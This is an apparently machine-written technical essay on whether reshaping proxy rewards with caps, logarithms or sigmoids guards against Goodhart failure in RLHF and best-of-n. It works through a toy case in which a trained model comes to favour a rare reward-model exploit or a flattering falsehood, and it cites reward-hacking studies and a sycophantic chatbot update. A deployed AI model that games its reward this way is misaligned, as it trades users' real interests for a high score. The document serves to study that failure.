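# Limits of reward reshaping as a defence against Goodhart failure

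## Proxy rewards, their errors and the curves used to reshape them

Reward reshaping techniques alter the score that an AI system learns from. Developers can rarely measure directly what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy reward, a number that tracks the real aim well enough to be useful but doesn't always match it. Training hard on this number can make the real outcome worse. A common defence that is easy to apply keeps the same proxy but passes its scores through a curve before training. The curve may be a cap, which treats all scores above a ceiling as equal, a logarithm, or an S-shaped sigmoid. It reduces the influence of very high scores, which look the most suspicious. How much this can help depends on the kind of error in the score and on how the training procedure turns scores into behaviour.

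### Goodhart's law and mis-ranking

The underlying problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people rely on it for control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it in 1997.

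A proxy can be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that equals an outcome's true value, meaning its actual quality, plus a constant. This proxy gets every score wrong but still ranks all outcomes correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of many candidates does no damage. Harm comes from mis-rankings, where the proxy scores the worse of two outcomes higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), likewise defines reward misspecification as a failure to preserve the true objective's ordering of outcomes.

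In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a proxy fails under pressure into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them in plain words. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone ends up with a team somewhat worse than its height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation selects cases outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. For instance, longer answers may well be better throughout the training data, but a score learned from that data will keep rising with length long after the extra length stops helping readers.

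*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the case where noise is the proxy's only error. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then expected true value rises linearly with the proxy, at a slope of Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)). It rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls as the proxy increases. True value that rises and then falls therefore suggests noise with a different distribution, or one of the other mechanisms of Goodhart failure.

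Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while true value falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised model earns higher scores even on fresh prompts, but the score measures true value imperfectly. One of the chapter's examples is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the chatbot warmly agreed with a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet.

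### From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of teaching a language model qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality examples to produce the base model. The base model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, people mark the answer they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each response a single number, the proxy reward. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher proxy rewards.

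The link between numbers and preferences is normally the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The reward model gives the probability that raters pick response A over response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means that raters pick A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, because this expression depends only on differences between scores, comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. The position of zero starts to matter when the scores are reshaped with a nonlinear curve.

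A reward model is trustworthy, if anywhere, on text like the text it saw in training. Developers therefore charge the language model for straying from the base model. The density ratio of a response is how many times likelier it is under the trained model than under the base model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the trained model's own responses. Training then maximises

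average of f(r) − beta × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where beta sets the strength of the penalty and f is whatever curve the developers apply to the reward. Ordinary RLHF has f(r) = r.

This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible distribution over responses y is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(f(r(y)) / beta) / Z

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability and Z, the sum of the numerators over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substitute the formula into the objective, and for any candidate distribution q the objective becomes beta × log Z − beta × KL(q ‖ p). The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so p wins.

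The normalising constant Z cancels when two responses are compared. Training multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by exp((f(r₁) − f(r₂)) / beta). With f(r) = r and beta = 0.5, a two-point lead in score multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. At the optimum, the only properties of a response that directly affect its probability are its base probability and its reshaped score, so its true value has no direct effect.

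The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and states that it exists only if the base model's average of exp(f(r) / beta) is finite. This condition holds for any reward with an upper bound, but not for one with a heavy upper tail, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential. In practice, training only approximates the optimum. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), moves in small steps and uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, to steady them.

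Best-of-n draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a transform that preserves the order and creates no ties doesn't change which response is kept. The standard formula gives the method's divergence from the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

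### How researchers came to measure overoptimisation

Practitioners had often seen overoptimisation but rarely measured it, because each measurement requires a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

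The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept going up. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R then followed

- best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

with a and b fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, which peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it began at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level e times further out, so its decline is gentler. Gao and colleagues had settled on the parabola using n up to 1,000 and only afterwards ran n up to 60,000, which makes that extrapolation a genuine prediction.

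Some of their other results bear on defences. Larger proxy models gave a smaller b, so the fall came later and was milder. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. In their runs, the KL penalty gave no advantage over stopping early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it, although they warn that this could be sensitive to the training settings. The design also limits what the curves can show. Because the gold model is itself a model of human preference, they measure the gap between proxy and gold but not the gap between gold and people.

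Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern while complicating it. Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods such as DPO, which train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score and fits the same reinforcement learning formula to win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

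More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting new preferences on the latest model's output and retraining the reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth under every design they tried. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fits about as well for their smallest proxy, so the exact form is open to some doubt. The evidence that growth is slow is stronger, because growth in proportion to the data, or even to its square root, fits far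 worse.

Better accuracy on a fixed test set does not guarantee better training results either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train writers. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on held-out stories, but judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings. One writer trained under a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

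All of these studies use a model in place of ground truth. Legal questions with known answers allow a more direct check. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43 as its proxy reward rose. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. They also grew longer and contained more citations and legalese.

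In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) again used human raters, but only for very gentle optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.10. They used the exponential formula above to reweight fixed pools of rated texts towards high proxy scores, and approximated the gain in human-rated quality by A × d + B × d², where d is again the square root of the divergence. A is proportional to the correlation between proxy score and human-rated quality, and a negative B means that the gain is already levelling off. The formula has the same algebraic form as the best-of-n parabola, but Choi and colleagues claim accuracy only near the starting point and do not treat a negative B as a forecast of collapse.

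Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make true value rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which responses the proxy scores wrongly and how strongly optimisation favours them.

### The curves

A monotone transform is a function applied to the reward that never reverses the order of two scores, and a strictly monotone one also creates no ties. The curves developers commonly use are all monotone, but they differ in where they become flat.

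| Curve | f(r) | Bounded above? | Bounded below? | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at c | the smaller of r and c | yes, at c | no | all scores from c upwards |
| Clip to the range b to c | r, held between b and c | yes, at c | yes, at b | all scores from c upwards, and all from b downwards |
| Logarithm | log r, for r above 0 | no | no | none |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) | yes, at 1 | yes, at 0 | none |
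| Log-sigmoid | −log(1 + exp(−r)) | yes, at 0 | no | none |

The logarithm is the odd one out. It flattens as scores rise but never approaches a ceiling, and it needs positive scores to work on, which is why people often use log(1 + r) on scores that start at zero; that version has a floor at 0. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid are saturating transforms: they flatten towards a limit. Under the sigmoid, a step from 0 to 1 in the raw score adds 0.23, and a step from 5 to 6 adds 0.004. The log-sigmoid behaves almost identically at the top and quite differently at the bottom, where it is close to the raw score itself. A step from −6 to −5 adds almost exactly 1, against 0.004 for the sigmoid. A developer who wants to play down spectacular successes and keep the full penalty for bad failures would pick the log-sigmoid. (In exact arithmetic neither creates ties. On a computer, rounding eventually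 does.)

The position of the bend in a reshaping curve depends on the reward's zero point, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves arbitrary. This is harmless when f(r) = r, because a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels against Z. With a cap or a sigmoid, however, the offset might put all of one prompt's responses on the flat part of the curve and none of another's. The centred reward therefore subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt from the proxy reward. The sigmoid of the centred reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the response to the reference.

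PPO's own clipping is easy to confuse with reward clipping. It limits how far the ratio of new to old probabilities can move in one update and does not change the reward.

"Reward shaping" also has an older and stricter meaning. In a task with many steps, such as walking through a maze, a designer may want to add hints along the way without changing which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to do this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the task's discount factor. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof. When the discounted hints are summed along a path of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s at the end) − Φ(s at the start). If the task runs on without end, γ is below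 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes, so every behaviour from a given starting state gets the same total, −Φ(s at the start). Single moves around a loop may still earn positive hints, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no behaviour can raise its total from the hints by going round in circles.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that potential-based shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant and shifting it by a constant are the only transformations that preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Caps and sigmoids lack this guarantee because they replace r with f(r), which changes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the closest equivalent of a potential is a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding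 such a term does not change the KL-penalised optimum. A reshaping curve does change it, which is why developers use one.

### A running example

A toy case with one prompt and four possible responses is small enough to work through by hand. Its two versions differ in the kind of bad response the proxy overrates.

| Response | Base probability, version 1 | Base probability, version 2 | Proxy reward | True value |
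|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0.60 | 0.501 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent answer | 0.099 | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | – | 6 | −2 |
| Flattering falsehood | – | 0.10 | 1.5 | −1 |

The exploit is a rare response, such as a string of unusual tokens that triggers a quirk in the reward model. The base model produces it once in a thousand tries, and its score is three times that of the best honest answer, so the proxy wrongly ranks it above all three honest answers. The flattering falsehood is common, at one response in ten, and its score is unremarkable. The proxy wrongly ranks it above the poor and good answers but correctly ranks it below the excellent one.

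Before any training, samples from the base model in version 1 have an average proxy reward of 0.504 and an average true value of 0.496, so someone looking at them would notice very little wrong. In version 2, the average proxy reward is 0.648 and the average true value is 0.398.

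## The case that reshaping cannot repair a wrong ranking

The exploit in the running example has a proxy reward of 6 and the excellent answer has 2, so no monotone curve, whether a cap, clip, logarithm or sigmoid, can put the exploit below the excellent answer. A strictly increasing transform makes no difference to a system that picks the highest-scoring response, or to best-of-n. It can make a large difference to KL-penalised training, but it cannot make the reward favour the better response if the original reward favoured the worse one.

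### Picking the highest score

Suppose a system always gives the response with the highest proxy reward, y\*. Every other response y has r(y) ≤ r(y\*), so f(r(y)) ≤ f(r(y\*)) for any nondecreasing f, and y\* still has the highest score after reshaping. If f is strictly increasing, no response with a lower reward can tie with y\*, so the set of top responses stays the same.

In version 1 of the running example, the sigmoid turns the exploit's score of 6 into 0.998 and the excellent answer's 2 into 0.881. This shrinks the exploit's lead from 4 to 0.117. A maximiser picks the highest-scoring output however small its lead, so it still produces the exploit, whose true value is −2.

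KL-penalised training approaches this case as the penalty weakens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as the penalty coefficient beta goes to 0, the optimal distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the base model can produce at all.

The proof assumes that each choice leads to one known score. When outcomes are random or rewards are summed over many steps, the order of the scores is no longer enough to determine which choice is best (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

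### Best-of-n uses only the order

Best-of-n keeps draw i when r(yᵢ) > r(yⱼ) for every other draw j. A strictly increasing f preserves these inequalities, so best-of-n picks the same draw from any batch whether it uses r or f(r). The base model generates the batches without using the reward, so reshaping doesn't change the probability of returning each response. The average true value of the responses and their divergence from the base model therefore stay the same. If several draws tie for the top score, they still tie after reshaping, and the same tie-breaking rule gives the same result.

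The explicit formula makes this easy to check. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores strictly below y, and suppose that no two responses have equal scores. All n draws score at or below y with probability (F(y) + p₀(y))ⁿ, and all of them score strictly below it with probability F(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that y is the best draw:

P(best-of-n returns y) = (F(y) + p₀(y))ⁿ − F(y)ⁿ

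*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives the same quantity, written as a binomial sum, and uses it to train a language model to imitate best-of-n with a single draw. The reward enters the training objective only through F, which depends on which responses score below y and not on how far below. Amini and colleagues note that the objective is therefore the same for every strictly increasing function of the reward, and suggest that this may make training less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the scores. That would help keep training stable, but it would not correct a wrong ranking, because any error in the order carries over into F.

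Applied to version 1 of the running example, the formula gives these average true values:

| n | Raw proxy, or any strict transform of it | Proxy capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| 30 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | −0.53 | 1.96 |

The middle column shows overoptimisation. True value peaks near n = 30 and then falls as the exploit turns up in more and more batches; with 1,000 draws it appears at least once 63% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "hacking threshold" for such a turning point. No sigmoid or logarithm can move it to a different n. The cap does better because it isn't strict: it creates a tie between the exploit and the excellent answer. (The last column assumes a random choice among tied draws.)

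The proxy's scores don't reveal the fall in true value. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts two known results about best-of-n. The selected response outscores a fresh base-model response on the proxy with probability n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, however bad the proxy is. But the shortfall in true value can grow roughly as the proxy's typical error times the square root of n.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw score with a calibrated reward based on how responses are ordered. This reward is the probability that a response outscores a fresh base-model response to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it never reverses the order of two responses. The paper proves that applying any strictly increasing transform m to the original score leaves the calibrated reward unchanged. Since m(r(y)) > m(r(z))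 exactly when r(y) > r(z), every comparison stays the same, and so does their average. Applying a sigmoid before calibrating therefore has no effect on the calibrated reward.

In version 1, the exploit gets a calibrated reward of 0.9995 and the excellent answer gets 0.9495. Calibration has bounded the scale, but the exploit still ranks above the excellent answer.

Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration reduces reward hacking, which seems to conflict with the claim that reshaping cannot repair a wrong ranking. They planted a false clue in the preference data by adding a phrase to the start of the preferred responses: "Sure" in the helpfulness data, and a stock refusal in the harmlessness data. They then tested reward models on pairs where the rejected response had the phrase. The calibrated models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. But their proof shows that exact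 calibration cannot reverse the order of two responses to one prompt, so the extra accuracy probably comes from another part of the procedure, such as how they fitted the calibrated models or estimated the calibrated scores.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that the best-of-n distribution is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective when beta = 1/(n − 1) and the reward is essentially the logarithm of the fraction of base-model responses that score no higher. Drawing more responses is thus equivalent to weakening the penalty. This reward, too, depends only on rank. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it resists reward hacking better than raw scores do, partly for that reason and partly because the logarithm penalises bad responses more than it favours good ones. They also say that too large an n eventually causes overoptimisation, as it does in the table above.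 A reward based on rank is unaffected by inflated scores that leave the order unchanged, but it does not correct errors in the order itself.

If only the order matters, the usual measures of reward-model error are the wrong ones for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error because doubling every score changes the error but not which response is selected. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true value disagree about which of two random base-model responses is better. They prove that when this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate against the base model, up to constants. Too many draws still lead to reward hacking, and the variant they propose to prevent this relies on something other than the score, since it penalises responses that are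 unlikely under the base model.

The average rate of mis-ranking can also be misleading, because under hard optimisation it matters far more whether the top of the ranking is right. In version 1 the proxy mis-ranks only about 0.2% of random pairs, since every error involves the rare exploit, yet an unrestricted maximiser ends up at −2. In version 2 it mis-ranks 16% of pairs, but a maximiser ends up at 2, the best possible value, because the excellent answer happens to have the top score.

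All of this assumes hard selection, which always takes the highest-scoring draw. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that picks one of the n draws at random, each with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the draw's reward and λ is a temperature. The sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter again. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as λ goes to 0. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a trial of soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice, four temperatures and 60 test cases, each repeated ten times. No single temperature was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the benefit was modest.

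### The odds of a mis-ranked pair

KL-penalised training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, so reshaping can change the resulting policy. Skalse and colleagues prove a general form of this for tasks with many steps, showing that policies that choose actions with probabilities exponential in their value remain the same under fewer changes to the reward than optimal policies do.

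Take a mis-ranked pair, with w the truly worse response and b the better one, so that r(w) > r(b). At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of w over b are the base model's odds times the exponential factor given earlier:

p(w) / p(b) = [p₀(w) / p₀(b)] × exp((f(r(w)) − f(r(b))) / beta)

Since f is monotone and r(w) > r(b), the difference in the exponent is zero or positive, so the exponential is at least 1 for every monotone f and every positive beta. Training therefore either raises the odds of the worse response over the better one or, if f makes the two scores equal, leaves those odds the same as in the base model.

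The central result in the case against reshaping is that a monotone curve f cannot reverse a wrong ranking. If the reward r scores a worse output w above a better output b, f can shrink the push towards w, or remove it by making the two scores equal. Reversing the push would require f(r(w)) < f(r(b)), which is impossible because f never decreases as the reward rises.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) state the same formula for any two responses in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that with beta at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of just 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. The sigmoid leaves the exploit ahead by 0.117, so it would offer no practical protection at that beta.

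They also derive the beta at which two responses become equally likely, which is the gap in reward divided by the logarithm of the base odds. The excellent answer starts out 99 times likelier than the exploit, and log 99 is about 4.6. With raw scores, the exploit becomes the likelier response once beta falls below 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. With the sigmoid, this happens only below 0.025. The sigmoid therefore allows a much weaker penalty, but the exploit still becomes likelier once beta is small enough relative to the reshaped gap.

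Removing the reward difference between a mis-ranked pair can also erase correct rankings, because a monotone curve can only tie two scores by tying everything between them. In version 2, the flattering falsehood scores 1.5, wrongly above the good answer at 1 and the poor answer at 0. To avoid rewarding the falsehood more than either answer, f must be flat from 0 to 1.5. The good answer then earns no more than the poor one, although the proxy had ranked those two correctly.

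A developer could repair version 1 by giving up monotonicity and using a curve that turns downwards above 3, which would put the exploit below the excellent answer. But the developer would need to know from something other than the score that responses scoring above 3 are bad, and the curve would also penalise any honest answer that scored that high. No function of the score can rank a good response above a bad one when both have the same score.

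### Ties under a cap

A cap at 2 gives the exploit and the excellent answer the same reshaped score. The exponential factor for the pair is then exp(0) = 1, so the excellent answer remains 99 times likelier than the exploit at any beta. As beta goes to 0, the poor and good answers disappear, because their scores are lower, and the two tied responses share all the probability, 99% to 1%. The average true value is

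0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 1.96

against −2 for the sigmoid, which preserves the exploit's lead. This is a very large difference between two curves that look quite similar on a graph, and the whole of it comes from the tie. The proxy contributes nothing to the choice between the two responses. The base model settles it, and the base model rarely produces the exploit.

GX-Chen and colleagues discuss the same property as a drawback. In training on mathematics problems, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Correct answers then keep their base-model odds relative to one another, so a rare but correct solution never gains on a common one, whatever the value of beta. A cap likewise preserves the base-model odds among responses that reach it, which is a safeguard when the rare response is an exploit but does harm when the bad response is the common one.

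The level of the cap matters a lot too, as the limiting true values show:

| Cap | Version 1 (rare exploit) | Version 2 (common falsehood) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In version 1, a cap at 2.1 would be no better than none, since the exploit would keep a lead of 0.1, and that lead would decide the outcome as the penalty vanished. A cap at 1.5 works well in version 1 but fails badly in version 2, where it ties the excellent answer with a slightly more common falsehood that the uncapped proxy had correctly ranked below it. Lower caps add more of the honest answers to the tie, and at 0 all responses tie and the result is the base model.

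The 99-to-1 split also depends on having a penalty, however weak. With beta at exactly 0, every mixture of the tied responses earns the same reward, so a model that always produced the exploit would be just as optimal as one that never did. Training may then settle on one of these mixtures for reasons unrelated to quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that training on average reward alone routinely collapses onto a few of several comparable outcomes, and that the objective itself causes this, not just a lack of exploration. The base model's odds therefore describe the optimum of the penalised objective, which a real training run may not reach.

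### Does a small error make the ranking harmless?

One objection to all this is that a wrong ranking need not cost much. Suppose the proxy is within epsilon of the true value v for every possible response. Let y\* be the response with the highest proxy reward and y₀ the truly best one. Then

v(y\*) ≥ r(y\*) − epsilon ≥ r(y₀) − epsilon ≥ v(y₀) − 2 × epsilon

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is accurate, and the middle step holds because y\* has the highest proxy score. The system therefore loses at most 2 epsilon of true value, however hard it optimises. The proxy may mis-rank any number of pairs, but only pairs whose true values are within 2 epsilon of each other.

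The guarantee is correct, and it shows where the problem lies. Serious Goodhart failure requires a proxy that is badly wrong on some responses, usually ones unlike those it was fitted to. Accuracy on average doesn't prevent this. In version 1, the proxy exactly equals the true value on 99.9% of the base model's responses and has an average absolute error of 0.008, yet it is off by 8 on the exploit.

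A curve such as a sigmoid cannot supply the missing accuracy. The guarantee concerns the distance between the score and the true value, and squeezing all scores into a range of length 1 does not limit that distance. After the sigmoid, the exploit scores 0.998 and its true value is still −2, an error of about 3.

No other monotone curve can do much better. Suppose response b is truly better than response w by D, but the proxy ranks w higher. At w, the reshaped score exceeds the true value by f(r(w)) − v(w). At b, it falls short by v(b) − f(r(b)). These two amounts add up to D + f(r(w)) − f(r(b)), which is at least D because f is monotone, so one of them is at least D/2. The excellent answer is better than the exploit by 4, so every monotone curve has an error of at least 2 on one of them. Scoring every response zero does exactly as well by this measure.

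Squeezing the true value onto the same short scale doesn't solve the problem. If both quantities lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, but the guarantee then only limits the loss to 2, and no loss on that scale can exceed 1 anyway.

### Average true value can still rise

Despite these results, reshaping can still be useful in KL-penalised training. The odds formula covers one pair at a time, but average true value depends on every pair, including those the proxy ranks correctly. In version 1, the cap at 2 never makes the exploit less likely relative to the excellent answer, yet it raises the limiting average from −2 to 1.96.

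Optimising even the raw proxy raises average true value at first, despite the mis-rankings. Differentiating the optimal distribution shows that, as 1/beta increases from zero, average true value changes at the rate Cov(f(r), v), the covariance of the reshaped score and the true value over the model's current responses. With raw scores, this covariance is positive at the base model, at 0.43 in version 1 and 0.29 in version 2. The exploit's probability rises relative to the excellent answer's from the start, but it is initially so low that the shift from poor answers to good and excellent ones outweighs the harm.

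The covariance depends on the order of the rewards and on the sizes of the gaps between them, so two curves that rank every response identically can lead to different average true values. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar and colleagues report a related effect. Before KL-penalised training, they applied exponential curves that preserved the order of the calibrated rewards and changed only the gaps between them. They chose the curves to suit models that would later be used with best-of-n. With a larger model as judge, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation.

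## The case that reshaping sets the attitude to risk and to trade-offs

The proof for a maximiser relies on each choice leading to one known score, which often isn't true. A model that starts on a plan may not know whether a tool will work or how a user will reply, and a task with many steps adds up many rewards. The best choice then depends on how much a high score in one outcome or step makes up for a low score in another, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. A curve changes those gaps, so it can change the choice even with no KL penalty.

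### Choices between gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a small example to show why the order of outcomes isn't enough to rank gambles. One gamble pays 2 or 4 and another pays 0 or 5, each with equal chances. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first is better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5, so it is better.

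In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when it makes sense to average such numbers. They assumed that a person can compare any two gambles, that the person's preferences never form a cycle, that small enough changes in probability don't make preferences jump, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which one the person prefers. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive affine transform, f(r) = a × r + b with a above 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and the size of a degree.

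It is easy to show that no other curve preserves every preference. Take three scores a < b < c, and a gamble that pays c with probability p = (b − a)/(c − a) and a otherwise. Its average is exactly b, so a maximiser is indifferent between the gamble and a sure b. A curve that preserves this indifference must satisfy

f(b) = (1 − p) × f(a) + p × f(c)

which puts the three points on one straight line. The same holds for any three scores, so f is straight over the whole range. Every cap, clip, logarithm or sigmoid that actually bends within the range of scores therefore changes some preference between gambles.

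Suppose a system can take a sure score of 4 or an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble averages 5, so the system prefers it. If scores are capped at 5, the 10 counts as 5 and the gamble averages 2.5, so the system prefers the sure score. Any cap below 8 changes its preference in this way.

Where a reshaping curve is concave, each extra point of score adds less reward than the one before, so a sure score earns more reward on average than a gamble with the same average score; where the curve is convex, each extra point adds more, and the gamble earns more. The logarithm and the log-sigmoid are concave everywhere. A cap is linear up to its ceiling, so it affects only gambles that can exceed the ceiling. The sigmoid is concave above its midpoint and convex below it, and a clip has a similar convex corner at its floor.

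| Curve | Sure 4 against an even chance of 10 or 0 | Sure −2 against an even chance of −4 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 against 5: gamble | −2 against −2: tie |
| Cap at 5 | 4 against 2.5: sure score | −2 against −2: tie |
| Clip to the range −3 to 3 | 3 against 1.5: sure score | −2 against −1.5: gamble |
| Sigmoid | 0.98 against 0.75: sure score | 0.12 against 0.26: gamble |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.02 against −0.35: sure score | −2.13 against −2.36: sure score |

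Below zero, the sigmoid can strongly favour gambles. An even chance of −100 or 0 has an average reshaped reward of 0.25, twice the 0.12 for a sure −2, because the sigmoid is already near its floor at −4 and the remaining 96 points barely lower the reward. This is an odd property in a safety measure, since a developer who adopts the sigmoid to discourage suspicious high scores also leaves little penalty for risking disaster whenever the alternative is mediocre.

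People show a similar pattern. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) account of risky choice, the value people attach to outcomes is concave for gains and convex for losses. But the value curve is steeper for losses than for gains, whereas the sigmoid is symmetric about its midpoint.

### A risky exploit

Version 1 of the running example becomes a gamble if the exploit can fail. Suppose a system can either give the excellent answer, which scores 2 for certain, or attempt the exploit, which scores 6 with probability p and otherwise produces a poor answer that scores 0. With raw scores, the attempt has the higher expected reward when 6p > 2, which means p must be above 33%. With the sigmoid, p must be above 77%. With a cap at 2, the attempt never has the higher expected reward, and it ties only if success is certain.

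At a success rate of 40%, the sigmoid moves a maximiser from the exploit, with an average true value of −0.8, to the excellent answer, with a true value of 2. This benefit doesn't depend on a KL penalty. But the sigmoid would also steer the maximiser away from an honest attempt at something difficult. If the risky response were a proof truly worth 6, with the same 40% chance of success, its average true value would be 2.4, but the maximiser would still choose the safer answer, because its choice depends only on the scores and their probabilities, which are the same in both cases.

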